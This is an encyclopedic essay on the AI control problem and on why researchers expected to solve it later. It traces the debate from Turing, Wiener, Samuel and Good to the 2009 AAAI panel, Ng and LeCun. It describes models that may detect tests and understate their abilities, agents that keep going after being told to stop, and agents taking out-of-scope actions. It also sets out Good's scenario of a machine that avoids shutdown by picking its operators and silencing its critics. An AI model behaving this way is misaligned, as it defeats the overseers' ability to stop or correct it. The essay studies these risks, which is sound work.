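# The Control Problem: Whether Superintelligent AI Can Be Controlled, and the Expectation That This Could Be Solved Later

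## What is the control problem, and what does leaving it for later mean?

The control problem is the problem of how to keep an AI system much more intelligent than people acting as they intend. Computer scientists have discussed it since the 1950s, long before anyone could build such a system. Many of them expected to build one first and work out how to control it later. Whether this deferral is reasonable depends on what "control" and "unsolved" mean.

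### Superintelligence, control and alignment

A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the control problem to a wide public, used a similar definition. A chess program that beats every human player does not qualify, because it can only play chess. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, distinguishes superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its glossary defines AGI as AI that does most cognitive work as well as humans do, and superintelligence as AI that far exceeds humans at any cognitive work. Intelligence here means only the ability to accomplish goals, so the definition leaves open whether such a system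 would be conscious or kind.

Control, in the engineer's sense that Casper and Mindermann adopt, means monitoring a system once it exists and intervening where needed. Alignment means making the system's own goals and behaviour match what people intend. In the essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of the AI developer OpenAI, divides alignment into two kinds. Goal alignment is whether a system tries to accomplish the goal it is given, and value alignment is whether it holds to general principles when its instructions are unclear or its situation is new. An assistant that works hard to find the cheapest flight shows goal alignment. If it also declines to pay with a stranger's card, though nobody told it not to, it shows value alignment.

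A system can be aligned without being controllable. In *Position*, Li, Feng and Sun (2026) define controllability as a system's ability to remain reliably interruptible, overridable, redirectable and constrainable while it runs. They argue that well-aligned behaviour on average does not guarantee this. For example, a helpful agent may still carry on after someone tells it to stop. Control is also possible without alignment, as when a prison controls inmates without changing their goals.

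The phrase "control problem" is used for both ideas, which causes some confusion. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes a narrow sense, how humans can remain in control of a system once it is superintelligent, from a wide sense, how to make sure the system turns out to be good by human standards. The wide sense is nearly a synonym for value alignment. In the narrow sense, alignment is one possible way to keep control, and people could in principle use others.

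### Limiting what a system can do, or shaping what it wants

Bostrom treated the control problem as a case of what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests may differ. A shop owner who leaves a cashier alone with the day's takings has this problem. Most owners use a mix of two methods. Capability control limits what the agent can do, whatever the agent wants, for example by fitting a time-locked safe that the cashier cannot open. Motivation selection means looking for an agent with suitable motives, such as a cashier who has no wish to steal.

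For AI, capability control methods include boxing (limiting contact between the system and the outside world), stunting (restricting its abilities or its information) and tripwires (tests that shut the system down if it crosses a set line). *Superintelligence 13*, a guide written for a 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book, points out that a boxed system must still interact with the world to be useful, and that it is hard to stunt a system enough to make it safe without making it worthless. The guide adds that a restricted system may fall behind an unrestricted one built by somebody less careful. On this view, capability control gains time, as slowing down research does. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, reports general agreement that such methods are temporary measures at best.

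If motivation selection works, the system shares its makers' goals and does not need to be confined. But it requires more of the makers, who must know what they want and give the machine those goals accurately. Bostrom held that either kind of method has to be in place before a system reaches superintelligence. According to a commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), his reason was that after that point the system could have a decisive strategic advantage over people.

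### When the overseer cannot check the work

Developers have become fairly good at controlling chatbots that answer everyday questions. Someone who asks for a recipe or a summary of a letter can judge the reply, and training uses such judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and training then makes the better-rated kinds of answer more likely. This works only to the extent that the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that humans would not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, and that its alignment techniques would therefore not scale to superintelligence.

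Suppose a system designs the software for a national power grid, and no engineer can fully follow the design. The raters can then reward only what looks right to them, so a sound design and a merely convincing one get the same marks, and training no longer favours the sound one. Ordinary testing also helps less, because a capable system may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Casper and Mindermann include among current research priorities evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may understate its abilities. Pachocki says future systems must have values that they hold whether or not they believe humans are supervising them.

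One remedy, which researchers call scalable oversight, is to have other machines do the checking. In a typical scheme, two strong systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Casper and Mindermann warn that such schemes might not scale to superhuman systems and that nobody has verified the alignment of the machines doing the overseeing. They also report that developers already use AI inside their companies to automate safety evaluation and oversight. So the harder task begins piecemeal, before anyone builds a superintelligence, wherever the people responsible for checking a system's work can no longer do so.

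### The dispute over what "control" means

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even writers who discuss loss of control at length do not first define control. They found definitions in the literature based on failed human oversight, systems operating outside human control, systems actively undermining that control, and "scheming". Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also found that some definitions stress the loss of reliable direction while others require that there be no clear path to regaining control. It proposed three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), a report author uses "loss of control" for a gradual erosion of human oversight that is already under way.

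Chin and colleagues propose to start from people's goals. Control, for them, is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, which happens anyway, and nobody who hopes to win a fair lottery is in control of the result. To be in control, a person or group must meet four conditions:

- the ability to set goals and to change them;
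- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough range of response to cope with whatever gets in the way;
- sub-goals that agree sufficiently with one another and with the main goal.

AI can damage any of these without taking charge of anything. For example, courts flooded with AI-generated fake evidence may become unable to do their work. So people can lose control to systems far below superintelligence, and Chin and colleagues hold that this has long been possible.

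Their complaint about vocabulary is fair, because two organisations that count "loss of control incidents" under the definitions above would get very different totals. But under the replacement, people would have to settle case by case what "plausibly" and "reliably" mean. It also puts an overloaded court on the same scale as a machine that nobody can switch off. This difference matters for deferral because people can repair the court afterwards. The older, narrower meaning remains more useful for asking whether people could still direct and correct a superintelligence.

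Even in the narrow sense, control can take several forms. Yampolskiy imagines a passenger who says "Please stop the car!" to a self-driving car. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and pulls in at the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for a command and drives to the gym because it has judged that the passenger could use a workout. The passenger has less command over the car as it does more to look after them. Yampolskiy concludes that neither end of this range provides both control and safety. The example alone doesn't establish that, but it does show that a passenger can be well served without being in control, and vice versa.

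### Three meanings of "unsolved"

People who call the control problem unsolved may be making any of three claims.

The mildest claim, which AI developers make themselves, is that no method for controlling superintelligent AI exists yet. One may still be found, just as powered flight was unsolved in 1890 but achieved later. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had no solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

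Another claim is that nobody knows whether a method can exist. Yampolskiy searched for a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable in principle and found none. He found that the informal arguments against controllability also lacked proofs. He writes that the problem might be solvable, unsolvable, undecidable or partly solvable, and that nobody could say with any confidence which.

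The strongest claim is that no method can exist. Computer science has such problems. One is the halting problem, which is to determine, for every possible program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. No program can do this. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) applies the same style of reasoning to containing a superintelligent machine.

The two weaker claims can be true together. The strongest would permanently settle whether control is possible, and it needs a different kind of support, because a long run of failed attempts shows little more than that no method exists yet. The safety researcher Paul Christiano, whom Yampolskiy quotes, says that clean algorithmic problems are usually either solved within ten years or found to be provably impossible, and that early failures are weak evidence of difficulty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to work on the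 problem full time, points out that "cannot" covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single working method would refute the claim.

Debates about the control problem can go wrong when people confuse "unsolved" with "unsolvable." Suppose a researcher tells a parliamentary committee that the problem is unsolved, meaning that no method exists yet. A member takes this to mean that no method can exist, and replies that people once said the same of flying machines. The reply doesn't address the researcher's claim, and the committee still has no method and no reason to expect one by a given date. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that control is possible because nobody has proved it impossible.

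The slip happens in print too. Yudkowsky once wrote that "Friendly AI", his term for AI designed to be benevolent, is impossible, and Yampolskiy lists the remark among statements against controllability. But in the same essay, Yudkowsky also wrote of the problem, "It's not truly impossible, I can see that much." He explained elsewhere that by "impossible" he had always meant that he could not see any way to do it, and Yampolskiy's paper quotes that explanation in its introduction.

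The distinction matters in practice because each meaning calls for a different response. If no method exists yet, the natural response is more research. If nobody knows whether one can exist, it makes sense to investigate that before relying heavily on finding one. A proof that none can exist would be a reason not to build the machine, and Christiano thinks it would make it easier for everyone to agree not to.

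### Deferral and its four forms

Deferral means building capable AI first and expecting to work out how to control it afterwards. People who defer can still accept that the problem exists. OpenAI, for example, wrote in *AI progress and recommendations*, published in November 2025, that obviously nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. People who defer believe both that the problem is solvable and that a late solution can still come in time. Yudkowsky has said that he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances with 200 years to work and no penalty for failure. He also thought it more likely that the problem was solvable but nobody would get round to solving it in time than that it was impossible.

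*The unfinished fable of the sparrows* (Bostrom, Oxford University Press blog, 2014) illustrates the choice to leave control for later. A flock of sparrows decides to find an owl's egg and raise the owl among them. One sparrow, Scronkfinkle, suggests that they first think about how to tame an owl. Pastus, the elder, replies that taming an owl sounds extremely hard and that they should start by finding an egg, which will be hard enough. Most of the flock flies off to search, and the few who stay to study taming find that Pastus was right about the difficulty, especially with no owl to practise on. Bostrom sympathises with Scronkfinkle, but his story includes the other side's best argument, that it is hard to learn to control something that does not exist.

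Deferral comes in four forms, and people often hold more than one.

Leaving the control problem for later can mean waiting until powerful AI is near. The researcher Tobias Baumann, quoted by Yampolskiy, expects that large resources will go into alignment if it becomes clear that the problem is serious. This is partly why he put the chance of solving alignment, in a narrow sense, at about 80 to 90 per cent. Waiting assumes that people will recognise when powerful AI is near and that they will still have enough time to solve the problem.

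**One form of the expectation is that understanding will come with building.** In remarks reproduced in *Superintelligence 13*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly called control an engineering problem: if people dislike what the AIs do, "then we change their algorithms." He added that, as far as he could tell, no AI had made a decision its creators regretted. That claim is now out of date, since Pachocki describes an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face in which OpenAI's agents took actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of their training. But Pachocki also says that OpenAI's progress on alignment and monitoring has been closely tied to progress in AI generally, which is evidence for Kelly's general view. This form assumes that the knowledge needed to control AI will arrive no later than the knowledge needed to make it capable, and that the system will stay open to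 correction in the meantime.

One approach is to **learn control on weaker systems**. Developers release or study each generation of AI and apply the lessons to the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that people in the field who expected AI to progress continuously could see the release of ChatGPT as a chance to learn, while those who expected sudden jumps could see it as a setback. This approach assumes that methods that work on systems people can check will still work, perhaps with changes, on systems they can't check.

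**Some expect AI to find the solution.** In 2023 OpenAI set out to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and to use it, with vast computing power, to align superintelligence. Pachocki still describes an automated researcher as a priority, and he doubts that, without help from more powerful AI, anyone will soon have a satisfactory theory of how trained systems generalise to new situations. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, in a passage that Müller reprints, wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." This form of the expectation assumes that people can trust or check a machine's advice on control before they know how to control the machine.

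## What did the first computer scientists say about controlling intelligent machines?

Good's proviso about a docile machine was part of a dispute that Alan Turing opened on the radio in 1951. Norbert Wiener made the central argument in 1960. Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, rejected it the same year, and Good returned to the question of safeguards several times between 1959 and 1970. They disagreed more about whether people would understand the machines they built than about what those machines would be able to do.

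### Turing and the power switch

Turing, the British mathematician who laid the theoretical foundations of computing, gave two BBC talks on intelligent machines in 1951. In *Can digital computers think?*, broadcast on the Third Programme on 15 May, Turing (1951) asked where people would stand if a machine could think more intelligently than they do. He mentioned one means of control in passing, "turning off the power at strategic moments", but said that even if this kept the machines subservient, people would "feel greatly humbled" as a species. Pigs or rats might in theory overtake us too, he said, but we have lived beside them for so long that nobody worries about it. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

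The other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), went out on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme from the BBC's Manchester studio. Turing said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, therefore, people "should have to expect the machines to take control". He referred his listeners to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Butler had warned as early as 1863 that machines would come to rule over people. Turing expected intellectuals to oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, but he thought this fear was probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

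Commentators disagree about how far Turing was joking. Even if he was entirely serious, he didn't explain how people would recognise the strategic moments at which to cut the power. Wiener's 1960 article is largely about why people might fail to recognise them.

### Wiener: criticism may come too late

Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In May 1960, the journal *Science* published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), which he adapted from a lecture he had given in Chicago the previous December. The paper begins by rejecting entirely the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. People took this to mean that a machine made by humans must always remain open to human interference and to a change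 of policy. But even if a machine's behaviour comes entirely from what people put into it, they may not be able to step in and change it.

Wiener argued that machines act much faster and more precisely than people over a limited range of tasks, and that this matters even if they are not more intelligent. He granted that people can in principle understand every element of a machine's behaviour eventually, but not necessarily before the machine has finished its task, or even within any given number of years or generations. Human criticism of a machine, though possible in theory, may therefore have no effect "until long after it is relevant". Similarly, by the time a driver sees a wall and tries to stop, the car may already have run into it. Wiener concluded that, to ward off disasters, people's understanding of machines should in general develop *pari passu* (in step) with the machines' performance.

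Wiener's condition is demanding, but it doesn't require people to understand a machine completely before they build it. They can work out the details later, as long as they do so before the machine does something they cannot undo. Under this condition, deferral is safe only if the delay is short, and the delay must be shorter for faster machines.

Learning makes the delay worse. The simplest game-playing machines of the time gave fixed weights to such things as the pieces gained or lost and their mobility, and chose the move with the highest total. A learning machine also stopped from time to time to work out from the record of past games which weights would have corresponded best to the games won, then played on with those. Wiener reported that checkers machines of this kind could clearly beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He wrote that they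 thus escaped from the "completely effective control" of their maker. The designer no longer had an effective understanding of many of the steps by which the machine reached its conclusions. Wiener also noted that the machines were clumsy in the endgame and played only fair amateur chess, and he expected the brain to stay ahead of them at some level for a long time, though that level might keep rising.

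### The broom and the bottle factory

People control things through feedback, by acting, observing the result and correcting what they do. Wiener pointed out that being able to stop a machine is therefore not enough, because the operator also needs to know in time that it should be stopped. He compared an operator without this information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have healthy muscles but falls because the brain doesn't receive information about the body's position.

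Two of Wiener's examples show that a remedy can exist and still come too late. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water, cannot stop it, and is close to drowning when his master comes home. A spell that stops the broom exists, but if the boy had had to look for it in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. The other example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The factory works properly and the owner could halt it on any day, but he may go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of bottles that nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

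Wiener gave no formula, but the number of unsold bottles is the daily surplus multiplied by the days the owner takes to find out and act. With a surplus of 1,000 bottles a day and a delay of 180 days, he is left with 180,000. If the surplus builds up ten times as fast, the same delay leaves him with 1.8 million. To keep the total at 180,000, he has to find out and act within 18 days. His understanding must speed up by the same factor as the machine, which is what *pari passu* means.

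Wiener's remaining stories are about the instruction itself. In W. W. Jacobs's tale *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and gets it as a consolation payment after factory machinery kills his son. Wiener saw the same danger in learning machines that might one day direct a nuclear war. The machines would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, a machine might win on points and still destroy the country.

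This leads to the article's best-known advice, that people "had better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire. Wiener was speaking of machines with which people cannot efficiently interfere once they have started them, because the action is too fast and irrevocable. An owner who counted his unsold bottles every evening would soon notice a badly worded goal and change it. When nobody can intervene in time, capability control has failed and the outcome depends on the goal the makers chose at the start.

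Wiener also argued by analogy with slavery. Slaveholders wanted slaves who were both intelligent and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He thought a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a duller Roman master. I. J. Good later described how a machine might do the same, but Wiener's analogy alone is the weakest part of the article. The Greek slave had wishes of his own before he was enslaved, and Wiener did not show that a machine would have any.

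### Samuel: nothing comes out that was not put in

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* includes an extract from his reply. Samuel argued that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and does not possess a will, and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions that it derives from them by rules the programmer also specified. To believe otherwise, he wrote, is to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion. This was, almost word for word, the belief that Wiener had set out to refute. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a version of the reply that includes the words "Wiener, to the contrary".

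Samuel's checkers program is a good test of his principle. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) reported that a computer could learn to play a better game than the person who wrote its program, in 8 or 10 hours of machine-playing time. Samuel gave the program the rules, a sense of direction, and a redundant, incomplete list of features that might matter in the game. He did not supply the features' relative weights, or even say whether each feature counted for or against a player, because he did not know. The machine therefore produced winning weights that nobody had put in. Samuel could correctly reply that he had put in the procedure for finding them. But if putting in a procedure counts as putting in whatever it produces, the principle holds for every program anyone could write, including one whose results horrify its author.

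Samuel's argument about purpose was stronger. His program's only aim was the one he gave it, to win at checkers, and it could only choose moves in a board game. Wiener's talk of escaping from control seems exaggerated for such a machine. The program's victories also proved less than people thought at the time. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the program was a monumental achievement for its day, but it fell short of the claims made about it and created the false impression that checkers was a solved game.

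But Wiener's argument about timing does not require a machine with a will. The bottle factory has no will and does only what people programmed it to do, including maximise output, yet its owner still goes bankrupt. An owner who fully accepted Samuel's principle could still discover the problem six months too late.

### Would control grow with understanding?

Samuel had not changed his mind when he wrote *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962), whose abstract describes the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two years later he explained his reasons to *Fortune* magazine, which reported them at length, mostly in paraphrase, in *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964). By then his program consistently beat him, but Samuel insisted that this did not make the computer superior to people in general. He said it won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do, in a few seconds,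 a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would take a person years.

Samuel meant his explanation of why the machine was not a genius to be reassuring, yet it comes very close to Wiener's premise. If a person needs years to go through an analysis that the machine acts on within seconds, any criticism comes long after the move. This is the delay that worried Wiener, though in checkers it leads only to a lost game.

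Samuel expected that future programs would modify their own rules, or the way they modify them, and that machines would design more powerful machines. He argued that none of this would happen until people had shown the machines how to proceed, which would require people to have a still deeper understanding themselves. He concluded that humans would stay in charge. In Burck's summary, people would become better able to control a mechanical brain to the extent that their understanding grew.

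Wiener and Samuel both thought that controlling intelligent machines depends on understanding them. Wiener wanted people to make sure that their understanding kept pace with the machines' abilities. Samuel thought it almost certainly would, because he believed nobody could build an intelligent machine without first understanding intelligence. His view is an early version of the expectation that understanding will come with building, and it depends on whether people actually build such machines that way.

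Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception, which was that people might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain and it might act independently of them. Researchers were already experimenting with devices that strengthened their own connections after a successful response, such as psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, which learned to recognise letters and numbers. Samuel thought constructing a reasonable facsimile of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck added that others estimated the cost of duplicating the brain's cells and connections at more than $1 quintillion, even at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. The article's own figures give a much lower total. Ten billion cells with 100 connections each would cost about $10 billion, or about $1 trillion with 10,000 connections each, the upper end of Burck's range.

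Today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks, distant relatives of the Perceptron, and their developers did not have to copy the brain or understand it. An automatic training procedure sets the strengths of the connections, much as Samuel's program found its own weights, but on a far larger scale. The developers know the whole procedure but only partly understand the systems it produces, and Pachocki's doubts about a theory of how trained systems generalise show how far this still holds in 2026. Samuel may have been right that control improves with understanding, but he was wrong that people could not build capable machines without that understanding.

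### Samuel's verdict in 1981

In 1981 the mathematician P. R. Masani asked Samuel to comment on an older paper by Wiener, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. Samuel liked this paper, in which Wiener saw no great harm in computers, and contrasted it with the *Science* article. In his drafts, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought it ironic that Wiener, who died in 1964, had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified". In one draft he added that Wiener's followers do science and civilisation a disservice by "flaying the computer for man's failings". Samuel admitted in the covering letter that he had found it very difficult to write a satisfactory review while disagreeing with Wiener so much.

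The drafts contain some evidence against their own conclusion. Samuel explained that Wiener had been calm in 1952 because he believed computers would always be far less complex than the brain. By 1981 chips with a million circuit elements were expected, and Samuel wrote that the gap had narrowed greatly. In two of the drafts he even supposed that these developments would have made Wiener's obsession much worse. Samuel therefore accepted that the original reason for calm had weakened, but he remained calm himself. He could point to twenty years in which computers had done a great deal of good. That record is evidence against predictions of an early disaster, but it is much less informative about machines that learn, because few of the computers in use by 1981 learned anything.

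In U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a reporter asked Wiener whether machines might someday get the upper hand. He replied that there was definitely such a danger if people failed to take a realistic attitude. He called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness", and he blamed people for it, not computers.

### Good: from the right aim to the docile machine

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking codes during the Second World War, assumed that machines would overtake people and asked what should happen then. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a research report for IBM, Samuel's employer, Good (1959) described how a sufficiently good machine could design a better one, which would set off an "explosion". He expected people to hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines, and thought the result might be a utopia or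 the extermination of the human race. The important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", an approach known as motivation selection. Good did not say how to do this or how to tell whether it had worked.

Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good discussed the saying that a computer will do only what its programmers tell it to do. He wrote that it had been useful for explaining early computers to beginners, but had "begun to wear thin" now that computers played checkers and proved elementary theorems, sometimes with better proofs than the programmers would have thought of. In a note he recalled his earlier suggestion that we should tend to say a machine has made a judgement when its designers and programmers do not fully understand the logic of its decision. This partly defined machine judgement by a lack of understanding,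 whereas Samuel thought that understanding had to come before intelligence. Good expected such judgements to result from reinforcement, the strengthening of whatever has worked.

He also answered the objection that a machine cannot have motives because it feels no pleasure or pain. He said that homing missiles, which are dangerous whether or not they want anything, behave as if they had motives, and that perhaps machines could feel after all.

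Good proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more money, a baby Newton. People could educate this last machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen by 1978. As a safeguard, he thought it desirable that there should sooner or later be only one such "oracle", under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. But he did not expect a conflict if America and Russia built the first two, because the machines would presumably decide to connect themselves into one, which could lead to world government. Although he was discussing control, Good counted it among the advantages that the machines would make this major political decision themselves.

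Good (1966), the paper with the docile machine, which many writers date to 1965, gave the "intelligence explosion" its lasting name. Good remarked that people seldom made this point outside science fiction. As Gizmodo noted, those who quote the passage often leave out the proviso about docility, along with the paper's opening sentence, which says that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. These omissions make Good sound like a simple enthusiast and hide his dilemma, which is that people need the machine soon but it is safe only if it is docile.

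### Why switching off may fail

By 1970 Good had become more worried. The abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) predicts an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, emphasises both its promise and its dangers, and suggests starting an association to deal with the dangers. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, reproduces the paper's most original passage, which is about the power switch.

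Some people had proposed to stand ready to cut off the machine's power. Good replied that it was not as simple as that, and described how the machine might get round them:

1. It recommends who should operate it, and advises paying these people well. It can choose older men, who would not worry about losing their jobs.
2. It replaces the operators with robots, so that nobody is left to switch it off.
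3. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", after the Luddites who broke machines in the nineteenth century, and later, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

At the start of Good's story, the operators can still switch the machine off. It only gives advice, which people follow because it seems sensible or because it suits them. Wiener's operator fails because he learns too late that he should act, whereas Good's operators could act in time but don't want to. Turing's idea of turning off the power at strategic moments also fails if the machine has picked the person who chooses those moments.

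The argument assumes that the machine aims to stay switched on, but the passage does not explain why it would. Samuel would have said that the machine could have this aim only if a programmer had put it there or had written the rules from which the machine derived it. Good's story is compatible with that, since staying on could be one of Samuel's subsidiary intentions, a step towards the task the programmer specified. Neither man worked this out, and formal treatments of shutdown came only decades later. Good concluded that people must keep an eye on the "motivation" of the machines, just as they should with politicians. The comparison is apt, though people have much more experience with politicians than with intelligent machines.

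Good wrote in the 1970 passage that even if the chance of an early ultraintelligent machine was small, the repercussions would be so enormous that it was not too early to consider it. He hoped that by 1980 people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and the safeguards, but there is little sign that they did. For the period between 1970 and 1980, lukeprog's timeline, which does not claim to be complete, lists only an article on how hard it would be to predict what such a machine would do and a novel about a program that spreads from computer to computer. In 1982 Good wrote that one could not rule out building the machine first and then asking it to solve the philosophical problems that stood in the way of making it ethical.

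## Why did most AI researchers expect to solve it later?

Good had hoped that people would discuss the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. The field's best-documented discussion came in 2008. It was organized by Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of a leading scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He asked a panel of prominent colleagues to consider the long-term effects of their work, and they saw no need to hurry.

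### The comfort of scientists

AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants. Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell University co-chaired the panel. Its members included Sebastian Thrun, a pioneer of self-driving cars, as well as Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both later became known for arguing against worrying early. The panel talked by email and phone for several months, and then 19 of them met at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 21 and 22 February 2009.

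*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's interim report (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), recorded overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The panel's subgroup on pace, concerns and control wanted scientists to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were, and to share the rationale for "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". The only rationale Horvitz and Selman gave was some remarks on how slowly AI was advancing. They did report a shared sense that more research on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do would be valuable. Some panelists also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that researchers could study how likely one was.

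The choice of Asilomar was partly symbolic. In 1975 molecular biologists had met there to discuss recombinant DNA, soon after they learned to modify genetic material and soon after a moratorium on the research. Horvitz and Selman admired the biologists' sense of responsibility but wrote that "the symbolism stops there". The biologists had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and AI scientists found the pace somewhat disappointing. Their comfort therefore depended a good deal on progress in AI remaining slow.

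Progress in AI did not remain slow. About five years later, in his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled the panel's general sentiment as "no high urgency for immediate action". The panel had felt that the warnings, which came from outside AI, were too alarmist. Since then a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly, Selman thought, because machines were finally starting to see and hear, so programs for reasoning and planning could at last work on real input. Much of this success came from neural networks, whose core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed vastly more computing power and data. Selman added that the field had not predicted the advance and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. This counts against the panel's lack of urgency, since its members were as well placed as anyone to see the change coming.

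Selman also saw a less reassuring difference from 1975, when the biologists could contain their experiments and ban some of them. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, such as face recognition. He preferred to build safeguards into the systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or separate AI modules that monitor them.

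Horvitz had set up a hundred-year programme of study at Stanford University. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) included loss of control among 18 suggested topics and said that anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted". A later report from the programme said that superhuman robots were not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that the report gave no argument or evidence for this. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (Russell, 2019), he compared the report to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He suspected that researchers were uniting against what they saw as an attack on their field. His suspicion fits Selman's recollection of warnings from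 outsiders, but it is a guess about motives, and the researchers also had arguments.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng, by then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, argued in 2015 that dangerous AI was too distant to work on. In an interview in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Overpopulation might become a pressing issue there once people had colonised Mars, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". The forum post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* quotes the same line (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"). Ng said that evil AI might be hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away, but that he did not know. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he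 repeated the comparison in answer to a question on the website Quora and pointed out that nobody had even landed on Mars yet.

Russell replied that the right time to start depends on how long the preparations take as well as on when the danger arrives, as it would with an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. He also thought that Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars was a poor fit. Nobody is trying to overpopulate Mars, but companies and governments are spending heavily to make AI more capable. Russell compared this effort to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

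Overpopulation on Mars would build up over generations, so settlers could wait to address it until they saw it coming, but they would need air on the first day. Ng's comparison works only if the control problem resembles overpopulation, and he gave no reason to think it does.

### Jet engines and house cats

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, had a different reason for waiting. He held that engineers cannot make a machine safe before somebody has designed it. In June 2023 he told the BBC, as TechSpot reported, that asking how to make such AI safe was like asking somebody in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. According to Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*, he added that an advanced AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that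 people who realised a system was unsafe wouldn't build it.

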